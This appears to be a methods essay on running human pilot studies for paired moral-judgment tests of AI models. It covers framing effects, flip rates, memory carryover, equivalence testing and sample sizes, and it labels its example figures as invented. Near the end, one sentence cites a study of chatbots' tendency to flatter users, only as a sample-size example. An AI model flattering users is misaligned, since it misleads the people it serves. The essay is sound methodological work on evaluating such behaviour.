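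Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that between-subject experiments alone can't accurately measure how far framing affects moral judgment. They tested four types of framing effect with a within-subject design, in which each person sees both versions of a case, and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. This suggests that at least some framing effects persist when people have a chance to notice that the two versions match.

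They also overlooked some within-subject work when they wrote that all earlier experiments on moral framing had been between-subject. A review by McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, found 19 articles with within-subject results. The average effect in these was d = 0.67. Unlike the d used to compare groups, this one is the average change in people's answers divided by the standard deviation of those individual changes. If the changes followed a bell curve, a value of 0.67 would mean that about three quarters of people moved in the usual direction and a quarter moved the other way. Some of the movement in both directions would be the ordinary instability that also appears on identical cases.

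In the largest study in *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged both cases in each of five pairs that the researchers regarded as morally equivalent. They rated the two cases differently in 62% of the 6,565 pairs of answers.

The 62% figure counts any difference on the six-point scale, so it is not a flip rate. Where the ratings differed, the average gap was about 1.7 points, so many people may have stayed on the same side of the scale. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong saw about half of all ratings change even when the dilemmas were identical. If the ratings in the 2026 experiment were similarly unstable, the edits would account for much less than 62%.

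One group in that experiment then judged all the cases again, still one at a time. Among the pairs whose two cases they had first rated differently, only 37% had the same size gap between ratings the second time. For the rest, people must have changed at least one of the two ratings.

Some of this would happen by chance, because a gap between two ratings that random variation helped create tends to shrink the next time. But if random variation is equally common in both rounds, new gaps should appear in other pairs and keep the total about the same. Instead, the total gap across all five pairs, including those without a gap at first, fell from an average of 5.1 to 3.7 points out of a possible 25. People became more consistent simply by answering again, perhaps because they reconsidered or remembered more of the cases. A pilot in which people answer once may therefore find more inconsistency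 than one in which they answer twice.

A within-subject design can also hide an effect that a group comparison would reveal. Uhlmann and colleagues gave 38 students both the Tyrone and the Chip versions of the footbridge case, half in each order. Answers to the two versions correlated at 0.98. 63% of the students gave exactly the same ratings both times, and the rest changed theirs only slightly. Counting flips would suggest that the names made almost no difference.

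But liberals who read about Tyrone first were less willing to endorse the sacrifice than those who read about Chip first, and each group then gave nearly the same answer to the other version. The first name they read seems to have influenced both answers. All 38 students said race should not count, so they had a reason to match their second answer to their first.

The evidence for this order effect is weak. The test had 68 degrees of freedom (roughly, independent pieces of information), too many for a sample of 38 people. It apparently counted each person's two nearly identical answers as separate evidence, which makes the result look more certain than it is. But the effect is plausible, and it means that a low flip rate alone doesn't show that a feature has no influence.

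### Smells, dirty desks and other surroundings

All the features so far are in the text that people read. Social priming researchers studied influences outside the text, such as a bad smell or a dirty desk. They thought small changes in people's surroundings could greatly alter their judgment without their noticing.

Much of that research has not held up. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, describes repeated failures to replicate priming effects in social psychology, while research on framing still looks solid. Simpler kinds of priming are real, such as when reading one word makes it easier to recognize a related one. McDonald and colleagues cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Landy and Goodwin, who found that things like smells and cleaning products influenced moral judgment less than many psychologists had claimed.

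In Uhlmann and colleagues' last experiment, 92 students unscrambled sentences containing words related to either patriotism or multiculturalism before judging the military attack. The patriotic words made students more accepting of Iraqi civilian deaths, but the overall result only just reached the usual cutoff for significance, and similar methods have a doubtful record. This is much weaker evidence than the experiments that changed the victim's name, though those also need replication with larger samples.

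Calling framing effects "solid" also needs some qualification, because correcting for publication bias cut their average size by more than half. The existence of the disease effect is well established, though.

Priming was supposed to show that people's judgments are unstable, but Knobe suggests that with framing, a person may have stable intuitions that contradict each other. Someone can feel that the safe program is right when the story gives the number of lives saved, that the risky one is right when it gives the number of deaths, and that the answer should not depend on the description. A pilot could test this for a particular pair. If Knobe is right about that pair, people should often change their verdict between the versions but rarely when they read the same version twice.

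The failed priming studies are mostly reassuring for a tester. A pilot doesn't need to control the smell of the room, and McDonald and colleagues found framing effects of the same size online and in person (both d = 0.50). But the failed studies aren't evidence about details inside a story. Changing the weather in a story changes what the respondent reads, so a null result about the real weather doesn't show that this edit is harmless.

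### Why a borrowed rate won't do

The effect varies too much among these studies to take a human flip rate from them and skip the pilot. McDonald and colleagues estimated how much the true effect differs between experiments, beyond what sampling error would produce. The standard deviation was about 0.32 around the average of 0.50. If the true effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −0.12 and 1.12. On an evenly divided question, that range runs from a shift of about 5 percentage points in the unexpected direction to about 37 in the expected one. The effect varied this much even though the experiments tested a single kind of edit, mostly on a single story.

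A net shift from an old study also isn't enough to calculate the excess flip rate. If each person's answers vary independently from one reading to the next, the excess is at least the square of the net shift. In the second row of the table of populations, for example, a shift of 20 points gives an excess of 4 points. For a shift of 9 points, the typical wording effect after correction, the minimum excess is less than 1 point. The actual excess could be many times higher if some people respond strongly to the edit or if people respond in opposite directions.

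Two findings come closest to the wallet pair. Most students in one survey thought a victim's gender was irrelevant to whether harming that person is justified, and keeping a lost wallet got similar ratings for "wrong" and "forbidden." Neither finding measures how many people would condemn the man and excuse the woman, so the tester has to show people those two stories to find out.

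## Should the same person judge both versions?

A pilot can count flips only if the same person judges both versions, because a flip is one person giving two different verdicts. But people who judge both may remember their first answer or work out what the tester changed, which a language model can't do if it gets each version in a fresh conversation. Showing people the two versions a week apart can reduce this problem. The pilot also needs a separate group to judge the same version twice, to measure how often people change their verdicts when the case stays the same.

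### What two percentages leave open

Suppose one group judges the man who keeps the wallet, another group judges the woman, and 60% of each group answer "wrong". The net shift is zero, but many people might still have given different verdicts if they had judged both.

Let a be the share of people who call the man's act wrong, b the share who call the woman's act wrong, and x the share who would call both wrong. Then a − x would call only the man's act wrong and b − x only the woman's, so the flip rate, the share whose verdict would change between versions, is a + b − 2x.

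A between-subject pilot measures a and b but not x. At most, x equals the smaller of a and b, which gives the lowest possible flip rate, |a − b|. At least, x is zero, or a + b − 1 if a + b is more than 1, because then some people must condemn both versions. The highest possible flip rate is therefore the smaller of a + b and 2 − a − b.

If 60% of people condemn the act in each version, the flip rate can be anywhere from 0% to 80%. At the upper end, 40 people in 100 condemn only the man, another 40 condemn only the woman, and 20 condemn both. In the original wallet example, with 70% and 66%, the range is 4% to 64%. Recruiting more participants would give better estimates of a and b but wouldn't narrow this range. The range is narrow only when nearly everyone agrees. If 97% condemn each act, at most 6% of people can flip, and a between-subject pilot may be enough.

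Readers tend to miss this gap between groups and individuals. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023), in *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*, surveyed 588 laypeople and 244 researchers about claims such as "people judged X as worse than Y". Most thought such claims described the majority of participants. In the wallet example, a report could truthfully say that people judged the woman less harshly on average, but only 10 of the 100 people did so, while 6 judged her more harshly and 84 gave the same verdict.

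A within-subject design doesn't prevent this mistake if the researcher reports only averages. McManus and colleagues admit that they did this in an earlier study of moral judgment. A pilot report should include the full two-by-two table of verdicts.

Two groups may also use different standards. McManus and colleagues describe an experiment by Michael Birnbaum (1999) in which people rated how large a number was on a ten-point scale. On average, the group that rated 9 scored it higher than another group scored 221, presumably because 9 made people think of small numbers and 221 made them think of numbers in the hundreds. Nobody who saw both numbers would say 9 was larger. In the same way, people who read about the woman might compare her with other women they have known, so "wrong" could mean something slightly different in each group.

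The between-subject design does have one big advantage, which is that someone who reads only about the man has no reason to suspect the study is about the finder's sex. McManus and colleagues also accept the design when asking the same person twice is impractical.

### Side by side or one at a time

A researcher who wants both verdicts from each person can show the versions together on one screen (*joint evaluation*) or one at a time (*separate evaluation*). Some researchers use "separate" only when each version goes to a different group. Showing the versions together rather than one at a time can change which of two acts people prefer.

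Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, asked 300 people what they would do about a runaway boxcar. One group could divert it onto a side track, killing one worker to save three, and 75.5% said they would. A second group could open a trap door and drop a man in front of it, killing him to save five, and 41% said they would. A third group faced both emergencies at once and had time to use only one switch. In that group, 45% chose to drop the man, 18.1% chose to divert the boxcar, and 37.2% chose to do nothing.

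Some of the fall from 75.5% to 18.1% was inevitable because the third group had an extra option. But the extra option doesn't explain why dropping the man became the most popular choice, when it had been the less popular act among people who saw each case alone.

Ratings can reverse too. The best example is a 2023 conference poster by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas*, which compared killing one person violently to save 100 with killing one person indirectly to save 5. Separate groups gave the violent act an average rating of 0.13 and the indirect act 1.32, where higher meant more morally right. When people saw both on one page, the ratings were 0.59 and 0.50. The order reversed, but the second pair of ratings is almost tied, so it is safer to conclude that a gap of about 1.2 points disappeared. The published article,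 *Moral preference reversals* (2024), also reports the reversal in a within-subject experiment.

These researchers varied things that many people consider morally relevant, such as the number of lives saved, so the changes in judgment aren't faults. But they show that a tester can't treat the two ways of presenting a pair as interchangeable. Showing the cases one after the other also differs from showing them together. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, people gave more priority to a treatment's effectiveness over quality of life when they saw two treatments together than when they saw them in sequence. In *Fallible but improvable*, people who judged equivalent cases a second time reduced their inconsistency by 38% if the cases appeared on the same screen and by 23% if they appeared one at a time.

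Someone who sees both wallet stories on one screen can easily tell that only the finder's sex has changed, so their answers mostly show whether they accept the invariance claim. If the tester plans to give the model each version in a separate conversation, people should also see one version at a time.

The form of the question also has to stay the same. In another of Landy and colleagues' experiments, 134 students came to the lab twice, about two weeks apart. In one session, they chose between the two killings or rated them, and favored the violent one that saved 100 people in 53% of pairs on average. In the other, they filled in the number of lives that would make the two acts equally right, and the numbers they gave implied the same preference in 86% of pairs. A pilot that asked "Is this wrong?" about the man and "How wrong is this?" about the woman could produce flips unrelated to the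 person's sex.

### Memory and guesswork

Even when people see the versions one at a time, they may remember their first verdict if they judge both in a single sitting. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, asked people a question near the start of a survey. About 20 minutes and 127 questions later, they asked them to reproduce their answer, and 60% could.

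Many of those people didn't need to remember their earlier answer, because they still held the same view or guessed correctly. The researchers compared people who said they remembered with people who said they didn't, and estimated that 17% gave the right answer because they remembered it. They also had some participants spend a minute judging whether sentences were grammatical, to interfere with their memory, but it didn't help.

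Remembering the first answer matters only if people use it when they judge the second version. Many probably do, because people like to be consistent. Schwarz and colleagues cite research by Cialdini and others in which about half of participants showed a strong preference for consistency.

Filler cases may help if they resemble the test case. In a 1990 Dutch study by van Meurs and Saris, memory effects disappeared after about 24 minutes when the questions in between covered a similar topic, but lasted 80 minutes when they covered other topics. Those estimates exclude people whose first answer was extreme, who were more likely to remember it. For the wallet story, other stories about money and temptation should make better fillers than questions about holidays. But 24 minutes isn't a safe minimum, since Schwarz and colleagues saw no decline in memory at longer gaps in their survey.

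A longer delay between the two versions is more dependable. *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023) reports that about 70% of people in the Dutch study repeated their answers correctly after nine minutes, and about 40% after two weeks. In the paper's own German study, some people still remembered their answers after four months, but too few to cause much error.

Four months is impractical for most pilots and gives people time to really change their minds, so a week is a compromise. The percentages come from 10- or 11-point scales, so they don't apply to a question with two answers. Someone who has forgotten their exact rating may still remember having said "wrong".

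Participants who notice that the man has become a woman may also repeat their verdict to avoid seeming sexist. The 38 students who judged both Tyrone and Chip in Uhlmann and colleagues' experiment may have done something similar, since they gave almost identical answers to both. People who read the same version twice have no such motive, so comparing their changed verdicts with those of people who saw both versions won't correct for this effect.

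Researchers can make the edit less noticeable by varying the sex, age and job of the characters in the filler stories. They can also ask participants at the end what they thought the study was testing. Randomizing which version comes first means that half of the participants judge each version before seeing the other, but it doesn't stop people from noticing the edit.

### Why both versions need a repeat

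As before, suppose someone calls the man's act wrong with probability p and the woman's with probability q, and each answer is independent of the last. The excess flip rate is then (p − q)².

In the earlier example, where p is 0.9 and q is 0.8, people change their verdict between the two versions 26% of the time. When they judge the same version twice, they change it 18% of the time for the man's story and 32% for the woman's, which averages 25%. The excess is therefore 1 percentage point.

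A tester might try to save money by repeating only version A. The excess would appear to be 26 − 18 = 8 points. If the tester repeated only version B, it would appear to be 26 − 32 = −6 points, as if changing the finder's sex made people more consistent. In both calculations, the change of sex shifts each person's chance of answering "wrong" by the same 10 points.

If only version A is repeated, the flip rate across versions minus the repeat flip rate is (p − q)(2p − 1), where p and q are the chances of a "wrong" verdict on versions A and B. This difference depends on how close p is to 50%, and at exactly 50% it is always zero. For example, if the chance of answering "wrong" rises from 50% for the man to 90% for the woman, people flip 50% of the time across versions and 50% of the time when they read the man's story twice. A tester with only that control would conclude that the edit had no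 effect. People who read the woman's story twice flip 18% of the time, so the average repeat rate is 34%, which is 16 points below the rate across versions.

Memory undermines this calculation because the second answer is no longer independent of the first. Suppose some people simply repeat their first verdict, and these people are no more or less decided than anyone else. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.8, the results would be:

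| Who repeats their first verdict | Flip rate across versions | Average repeat flip rate | Excess flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 26% | 25% | 1 point |
| Half, whether or not the story has changed | 13% | 12.5% | 0.5 points |
| Half if the story is identical, 30% if it has changed | 18.2% | 12.5% | 5.7 points |
| Half if the story is identical, 70% if it has changed | 7.8% | 12.5% | −4.7 points |

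Memory makes the excess too small when it affects all stories equally, and causes larger errors when it affects them unequally. In the third row, people are less likely to recognize the edited story, so they judge it from scratch and flip more often. In the last row, they notice the swap and take care to match their answers. Since (p − q)² can't be negative, an excess further below zero than a small sample would produce by chance is a sign that people's answers weren't independent.

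Researchers can make the stories equally recognizable by changing a minor detail for everyone in the second session. For example, the wallet could be on a bus in the first session and on a park bench in the second. Any effect of the new location then applies to people who read the same version twice as well as to those who switch.

This works only if half of the people who see both versions see A first and half see B first. Let p₁ and q₁ be a person's chances of answering "wrong" about the man and the woman in the first session, and p₂ and q₂ the chances in the second. If the answers are otherwise independent, subtracting the average of the two same-version flip rates from the average of the two cross-version flip rates gives (p₁ − q₁)(p₂ − q₂), the effect of the finder's sex in the first session multiplied by its effect in the second. A general tendency to judge more harshly in the second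 session cancels out too, unless it changes the effect of the finder's sex.

If the text changes between readings, the pilot no longer measures a true repeat flip rate, because nobody reads the identical story twice. A tester who needs that rate would need to keep the text the same.

### A protocol for one pilot

The following plan for the wallet pair uses identical text in both sessions. The researcher randomly assigns participants to four equal groups. The percentages are invented to match the original example.

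| First session | Second session, a week later | Share who change their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Man | 12% |
| Man | Woman | 17% |
| Woman | Man | 15% |
| Woman | Woman | 14% |

In each session, participants read 20 short stories about everyday wrongdoing in random order, one per screen, and can't go back. One is the wallet story, and the characters in the others vary in sex, age and occupation. Twenty is a guess at how many stories people will read carefully. A tester with many pairs can use the other pairs as fillers, as long as nobody sees two versions of the same pair in one session. In the next session, the same participant can then see the other version of one pair and the same version of another.

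After each story, participants answer "wrong" or "not wrong", with the same wording and options that the model will get. The second session opens seven days after the first and closes two days later. The remaining questions come at the end of that session, in this order:

1. What do you think this study was testing?
2. Did any of the stories seem familiar from last week, and had anything in them changed?
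3. Does the person who found the wallet have children at home, and roughly how much do they earn?
4. Should it matter, in judging someone who keeps a wallet, whether that person is a man or a woman?

The open question comes first because the later questions would give away the answer. The third question checks whether the edit changed anything besides the finder's sex. For that check, the researcher should compare only the people who read about the man twice with those who read about the woman twice, since neither group has seen the other version.

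The first session is a complete between-subject pilot, because every participant has judged only one version so far. If 70% condemn the man and 66% condemn the woman, the net shift is −4 points, and memory of the other version can't have affected it. After the second session, the flip rate across versions is 16%, the average of 17% and 15%. This is 3 points above the average repeat flip rate of 13%, an excess that only a large pilot could distinguish from zero.

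The second session also lets the researcher check for carryover. Some people who read about the man in the second session had also read about him the week before, while others had read about the woman. If 70% of those who had already read about him condemn him but only 60% of the others do, the earlier story has probably influenced the later verdict. The researcher should then rely more on the first session.

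The researcher should publish the rules for excluding participants before collecting any data. A reasonable set of rules excludes anyone who fails an attention check in either session, and leaves anyone who misses the second session out of the flip rates but keeps them in the first-session comparison. The attention check can be as simple as asking people to describe the decision they just made, which 18 of 219 people couldn't do in a later experiment by Barak-Corren and colleagues. The check should follow a filler story so that it doesn't draw attention to the wallet. Speed is a poor reason to exclude people, because leaving out quick answers in the kidney experiments didn't make the rest more stable.

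The main result should include everyone, even people who guessed the purpose of the study. Only people who switched versions could have noticed the swap, so excluding those who guessed would remove people mostly from the two groups that switched, which would then no longer be comparable with the other two. A separate count should show how many people noticed the swap and how often they changed their verdicts.

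## How many people and how many pairs does a pilot need?

The number of people depends on what the tester wants to learn about a pair. Sixty people can be enough to show that hardly anyone changes their verdict, but showing that an edit shifts verdicts by less than 5 points can take 3,400. To draw conclusions about a kind of edit rather than particular stories, the tester also needs enough pairs, and adding people can't make up for having too few.

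The table gives approximate numbers for one pair, such as the wallet pair. *Power* is the chance that a study reaches the right conclusion when an effect of a given size exists or, in an equivalence test, when there is no effect. The last four rows assume 80% power and a 5% risk of a false positive.

| Question about one pair | People needed |
|---|---|
| Is the flip rate below 5%? | 60, if none of them flips |
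| What is the flip rate, if it is around 15%? | 100 for a margin of ±7 points, 400 for ±3.5 |
| Do people flip more across versions (20%) than on repeats (12%)? | 330 who switch versions and 330 who repeat one |
| Do the flips favor one direction, if 15% of people flip and the net shift is 7 points? | 240 who judge both versions |
| Is the net shift smaller than 10 points? | 430 per version |
| Is the net shift smaller than 5 points? | 1,700 per version |

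### When hardly anyone flips

If the true flip rate is f, the chance that none of n people flip is (1 − f)ⁿ. With a rate of 5% and 60 people, that chance is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. So if 60 people judge both versions and nobody flips, the tester can be fairly confident that the rate is below 5%.

When nobody flips, the upper limit on the flip rate is about 3/n, where n is the number of people. Lowering the limit to 2% takes about 150 people, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300. A pilot in which 20 people all give the same verdict twice is still compatible with a flip rate of 14%.

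If one person flips, the pilot needs 93 people to keep the upper limit on the flip rate below 5%. Even if the true rate is only 2%, there is only a 30% chance that nobody in a group of 60 will flip, so recruiting more than the minimum is sensible.

This approach suits cases on which nearly everyone agrees, like the easy kidney choices. On a contested story, a sample of 60 will almost certainly contain some flips even if the edit has no effect.

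### Measuring the flip rate and the excess

For a flip rate f measured on n people, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(f(1 − f)/n). At a flip rate of 15%, the margin is ±7 points with 100 people and ±3.5 points with 400. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. In the original wallet example, 16 of 100 people flipped, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 23%.

The excess flip rate is harder to measure because it is the difference between two uncertain rates. To tell a rate f₁ across versions from a repeat rate f₂, each of the two sets of people needs to contain about

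n = 7.85 × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₁ − f₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. For 20% and 12%, the answer is about 330. The wallet pair's four-group protocol therefore needs 165 people in each group, or 660 altogether. If a fifth of participants don't return for the second session, the researcher has to recruit 825.

In the invented results for that protocol, verdicts changed 16% of the time between versions and 13% of the time when the same version was repeated. Distinguishing those rates would take about 2,160 people who see both versions and another 2,160 who see one version twice.

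In the earlier example, the edit lowers everyone's chance of answering "wrong" from 90% to 80%. Telling the flip rates of 26% and 25% apart would take about 30,000 people per group. Detecting the fall from 90% to 80% would take only about 200 people per group, with each group judging one version.

The excess is more useful when an edit pushes people in opposite directions. Suppose half of the participants go from a 30% chance of answering "wrong" to a 70% chance, and the other half do the reverse. The net shift is zero, but the flip rate is 58% across versions and 42% on repeats. About 150 people for each rate would be enough to tell the two apart. A tester who doesn't know which kind of effect to expect should look at both the net shift and the excess.

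### Which way the flips go

When the same people judge both versions, *McNemar's test* shows whether verdicts flip more often in one direction than the other. Suppose 200 people judge the wallet pair, half in each order. Twenty-two people condemn only the man, 8 condemn only the woman, and 170 give the same verdict to both.

The test uses only the 30 people who flipped. If the finder's sex has no overall effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way. The chance that 30 such flips would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 8 is 1.6%, so the imbalance is unlikely to be luck. A quick approximation gives (22 − 8)²/(22 + 8) = 6.5, which is above the usual cutoff of 3.84.

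The 170 people who didn't flip still affect the estimated size of the shift, because the difference of 14 people is divided by all 200. The result is 7%, with a 95% margin of about ±5 points. If two separate groups of 200 had each judged one version, with 70% condemning the man and 63% the woman, the margin would have been ±9 points, and the researcher couldn't have ruled out a difference of zero.

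A researcher planning for a 7-point shift and a 15% flip rate should recruit about 240 people, because 200 would give less than 80% power. Detecting a 5-point shift at the same flip rate takes about 470 people who each judge both versions. If separate groups judged the two versions and about 70% answered "wrong", detecting the 5-point shift would take nearly 1,400 people per version.

McNemar's test can't show whether the edit caused the flips, so the pilot still needs the groups that judge the same version twice.

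### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show invariance

If an edit raises the share of people answering "wrong" from 50% to 60%, a pilot that shows each version to 50 people will find no statistically significant difference about five times in six. A non-significant result from a pilot of that size is therefore weak evidence that an edit is harmless.

This mistake is common in psychology. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found 108 articles in one journal that used the words "no effect", almost all of which based the claim on a nonsignificant result.

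Human baselines for language models can have the same problem. *PICon* (2026) tests whether models that play a fictional person give consistent answers, and it recruited 63 people in five waves for comparison. After each wave, it compared everyone recruited so far with everyone recruited up to the previous wave. No comparison was significant, and the paper took this as support for stopping at 63.

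However, the last comparison was between a group of 63 people and 53 members of that same group, so the ten newcomers could change the overall average only a little. Assuming the spread of scores stayed the same, their average would have had to differ from that of the other 53 by about 2.3 standard deviations to produce a significant result. The baseline may well have been stable, but this test was very unlikely to find a significant difference even if it wasn't.

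In an equivalence test, unlike an ordinary significance test, the researcher starts by assuming that the edit matters and needs evidence to reject that assumption. Lakens recommends running two one-sided tests. With a margin of ±5 points, one is used to rule out a shift of −5 points or lower, and the other to rule out a shift of +5 points or higher. If both succeed, the researcher concludes that the shift is inside the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval is between −5 and +5 points.

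Here are some possible results with that margin:

| Estimated shift | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −2 to 4 | Equivalent |
| 3 points | 1.5 to 4.5 | Different from zero, but small enough to count as equivalent |
| 3 points | −6 to 12 | Undecided |
| 9 points | 6 to 12 | Different, and not equivalent |

Small pilots usually end up in the third row, which a tester who checks only for significance would read as a pass.

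Suppose there is no true difference between the versions, and a share p of people answer "wrong" to each. The pilot then needs about 2p(1 − p) × 8.57/Δ² people per version, where Δ is the margin. For p = 50%, that is about 1,700 people for a margin of ±5 points and 430 for ±10, in line with Lakens's table of sample sizes. If 90% of people agree, a margin of ±5 points requires about 620 people per version.

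These numbers apply when the edit has no effect. If the edit shifts verdicts by 2 points on an evenly divided question, the researcher needs about 3,400 people per version to show that the shift is within 5 points.

A pilot needs far fewer people if each person judges both versions. If 15% of people flip, equally often in each direction, about 515 people are enough for the ±5-point margin, compared with 3,400 in two separate groups. But people may match their second verdict to their first, so a researcher who relies on this design should at least check whether the first-session verdicts alone suggest a larger shift.

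Careless participants also make equivalence easier to show. If 30% of participants click at random, a true shift of 10 points shrinks to 7. Lakens points out that this problem applies to equivalence studies generally, since a badly run experiment can hide an effect. The attention check therefore matters more when a pilot aims to show invariance than when it aims to find a difference.

An equivalence test on the net shift also can't detect flips that cancel out. To rule out a large excess of flips among people who switch versions, compared with people who repeat one, the researcher can run a one-sided test that the excess is below, say, 5 percentage points. If 13% of people flip in every group, this takes about 560 people who switch and 560 who repeat. Even then, an excess just under 5 points would be consistent with a typical change of about 22 points in each person's chance of answering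 "wrong".

### Who sets the margin?

Regulators often set the margin for drug trials. Lakens doubts that psychology will get similar general rules and suggests that researchers with no theoretical or practical reason for a particular margin use the smallest effect their budget lets them study. With 100 people per group, that is 0.41 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points on an evenly divided question. This margin is a fair way to report what a small study can rule out, but it's a poor standard for a paired moral test, because a pair could pass even if the edit changed the verdicts of a fifth of the participants.

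Another option is to base the margin on an earlier study. For example, Lakens describes an experiment with only 21 people per group, in which those who had seen organic food made harsher moral judgments. The researchers who repeated it with 184 people set the margin at the effect that the original would have had a 33% chance of detecting, about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. The new difference was 0.03 points, and the equivalence test ruled out an effect as large as the margin. Any remaining effect is therefore too small for the original study to have provided good evidence of it, but the test doesn't show that such an effect would be unimportant.

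For a paired moral test, the margin should depend on how the tester plans to score the model. If a 5-point shift in the model's verdicts will count as a fault, a ±10-point margin in the human pilot is too lenient, because people could shift by the same amount and still be classed as invariant. Known effects are also a useful check on the margin. After correcting for publication bias, McDonald and colleagues estimated an average framing effect of about 9 points on an evenly divided question, which a ±10-point margin would class as no effect.

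Their collection also shows that researchers rarely use samples large enough for such questions. The experiments averaged about 178 participants per effect size. With that many people split into two equal groups, a researcher would have only a 31% chance of detecting the corrected effect. For 80% power, the researcher would need about 325 people per group.

The tester should choose the margin before collecting data and publish it with the result. People who rely on the test may want a stricter one, so the tester should also report the estimate and its confidence interval to let readers apply their own margin.

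### What 132 people can show

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) compared language models with 132 people who judged 20 scenarios, each in one of four versions. If the researchers assigned versions evenly, about 33 people judged each version of a scenario. For a scenario that splits people 50/50, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two versions is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25/33), or about ±24 percentage points.

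The survey therefore provides little evidence about any single scenario. To have an 80% chance of showing that an edit made no difference, the researchers would have had to count any change within about ±36 points as no difference. They chose edits they expected to matter, so they weren't trying to show that an edit had no effect.

The average over all 20 scenarios is much more precise. If the answers were independent, its sampling error would be about ±5 points. Sauter and Schirmer found average shifts of 8 to 12 points, with intervals of about 5 to 7 points on either side, so they could detect an effect for all three types of edit. But the percentage for the single scenario with the largest shift is not reliable.

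Sauter and Schirmer ran t-tests on the survey's 20 scenario averages. These tests account for how much the shift varied between scenarios, and they gave p-values below 0.01 for all three shifts. Sauter and Schirmer also fitted a statistical model, which gave p-values below 0.001. It allowed for differences in how willing people were to break rules and in how acceptable each scenario made rule-breaking, but it assumed that each type of edit had the same effect in every scenario. If the effects differ between scenarios, the model's p-values make the results look more certain than they are, and the t-tests are the better guide to whether other scenarios would show the same shift.

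### More people or more pairs?

Suppose a tester wants to know whether changing a character's sex affects moral verdicts in general, not just in the wallet story. The effect may be 15 points in one story and −5 in another. Recruiting more people gives a more precise estimate of the effect in each story, but it doesn't show what the effect would be in stories the tester didn't write.

Let τ be the standard deviation of the true shift from pair to pair, q the number of pairs, and n the number of people who judge each version of each pair. If all verdicts are independent, the standard error of the average shift is

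√(τ²/q + 2p(1 − p)/(nq))

Adding people shrinks only the second term. The table shows the 95% margin when τ is 10 points and people are evenly divided. A τ of 10 points is realistic, since the spread McDonald and colleagues found between framing experiments corresponds to about 13 points.

| Pairs | People per version of each pair | Total verdicts | Margin on the average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
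| 10 | 50 | 1,000 | ±8.8 points |
| 10 | 500 | 10,000 | ±6.5 points |
| 10 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±6.2 points |
| 100 | 5 | 1,000 | ±6.5 points |
| 100 | 50 | 10,000 | ±2.8 points |

A pilot with 1,000 verdicts spread over 100 pairs is as informative about the average shift as one with 10,000 verdicts on ten pairs. If the true average shift is 5 points, a pilot with only ten pairs can't reliably detect it, however many people take part.

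The same limit applies to experiments with words, faces or any other sample of materials. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) shows that when the number of items is fixed, power can level off well below 100% as participants are added. In a meta-analysis it cites, the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items. If a study has 300 participants and 10 items, or the reverse, adding ten to the smaller number usually raises power far more than adding ten to the larger, provided that people and items vary to about the same degree.

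Both versions in a pair come from the same story, so differences in how severely people judge the stories cancel out, and only differences in the effect of the edit remain. If the tester instead used one set of stories about men and an unrelated set about women, both kinds of variation would add to the error.

A pilot can include more pairs without giving each participant more work. Judd and colleagues recommend dividing the items into blocks and giving each block to a different group. In the wallet protocol, each person reads 20 stories, so five groups with different sets of 20 would cover 100 pairs.

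However, the tester can't treat those 20 verdicts as if they came from 20 different people. Suppose 100 people judge 20 pairs each, and the correlation between any two of a person's flips is 0.05. The 2,000 results then estimate the average flip rate only about as precisely as 1,000 independent ones would. The same caution applies to repeated answers from a model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), a study of chatbots' tendency to flatter users, reports that telling 50% from 57% takes 796 observations per condition. It treats this number as a rough guide because the calculation assumed independent observations, while the final analysis used repeated measures.

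Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that five to ten items, rather than dozens, can be more than enough in many situations if researchers choose them carefully and look at each one's result. He is more concerned about whether an item has an effect for the reason the researcher thinks it does. In one of his examples, an experiment used 20 pairs of stories about revealing somebody's secret. On average, people thought it more acceptable to reveal an intentional act than an unintentional one, but only 11 of the 20 pairs showed a significant difference. The largest difference was for a story about a man who had cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that people wanted to reveal the intentional cut to get the man help, not to punish him.

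An average shift near zero can also occur when individual pairs shift a lot. In another experiment that Simonsohn reanalyzed, students chose partners from photographs of people in expansive or constricted poses. They chose Black partners 23% of the time in one pose and 22% in the other. But for about half of the individual people photographed, the rate differed significantly between poses. Students chose one man 47% of the time in one pose and 13% in the other. So an average shift of zero over 100 moral pairs would not show that each pair was invariant.

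Whether a tester needs many pairs therefore depends on what the results are for. To check whether the wallet pair is fit for use, the tester needs many people but only that pair. To compare people with a model on a fixed set of 200 pairs, the tester needs human verdicts on those pairs alone. To claim that people or models respond to a character's sex in general, the tester also has to allow for how the results might have differed with other pairs. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI benchmarks. NIST, the US standards agency that published the report, explains that "benchmark accuracy" describes performance on a fixed set of questions, while "generalized accuracy" describes performance on the wider population of similar questions.

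### False alarms and lucky pairs

If a tester checks 100 pairs for a difference at the 5% level, about five will look significant even if no edit has any effect. The chance of at least one false alarm is over 99% if the tests are independent. Now suppose that 10 of the 100 edits have real effects and the pilot has 80% power. It will flag about 8 of those 10 and 4 or 5 of the 90 edits with no effect, so more than a third of the flagged pairs will be false alarms.

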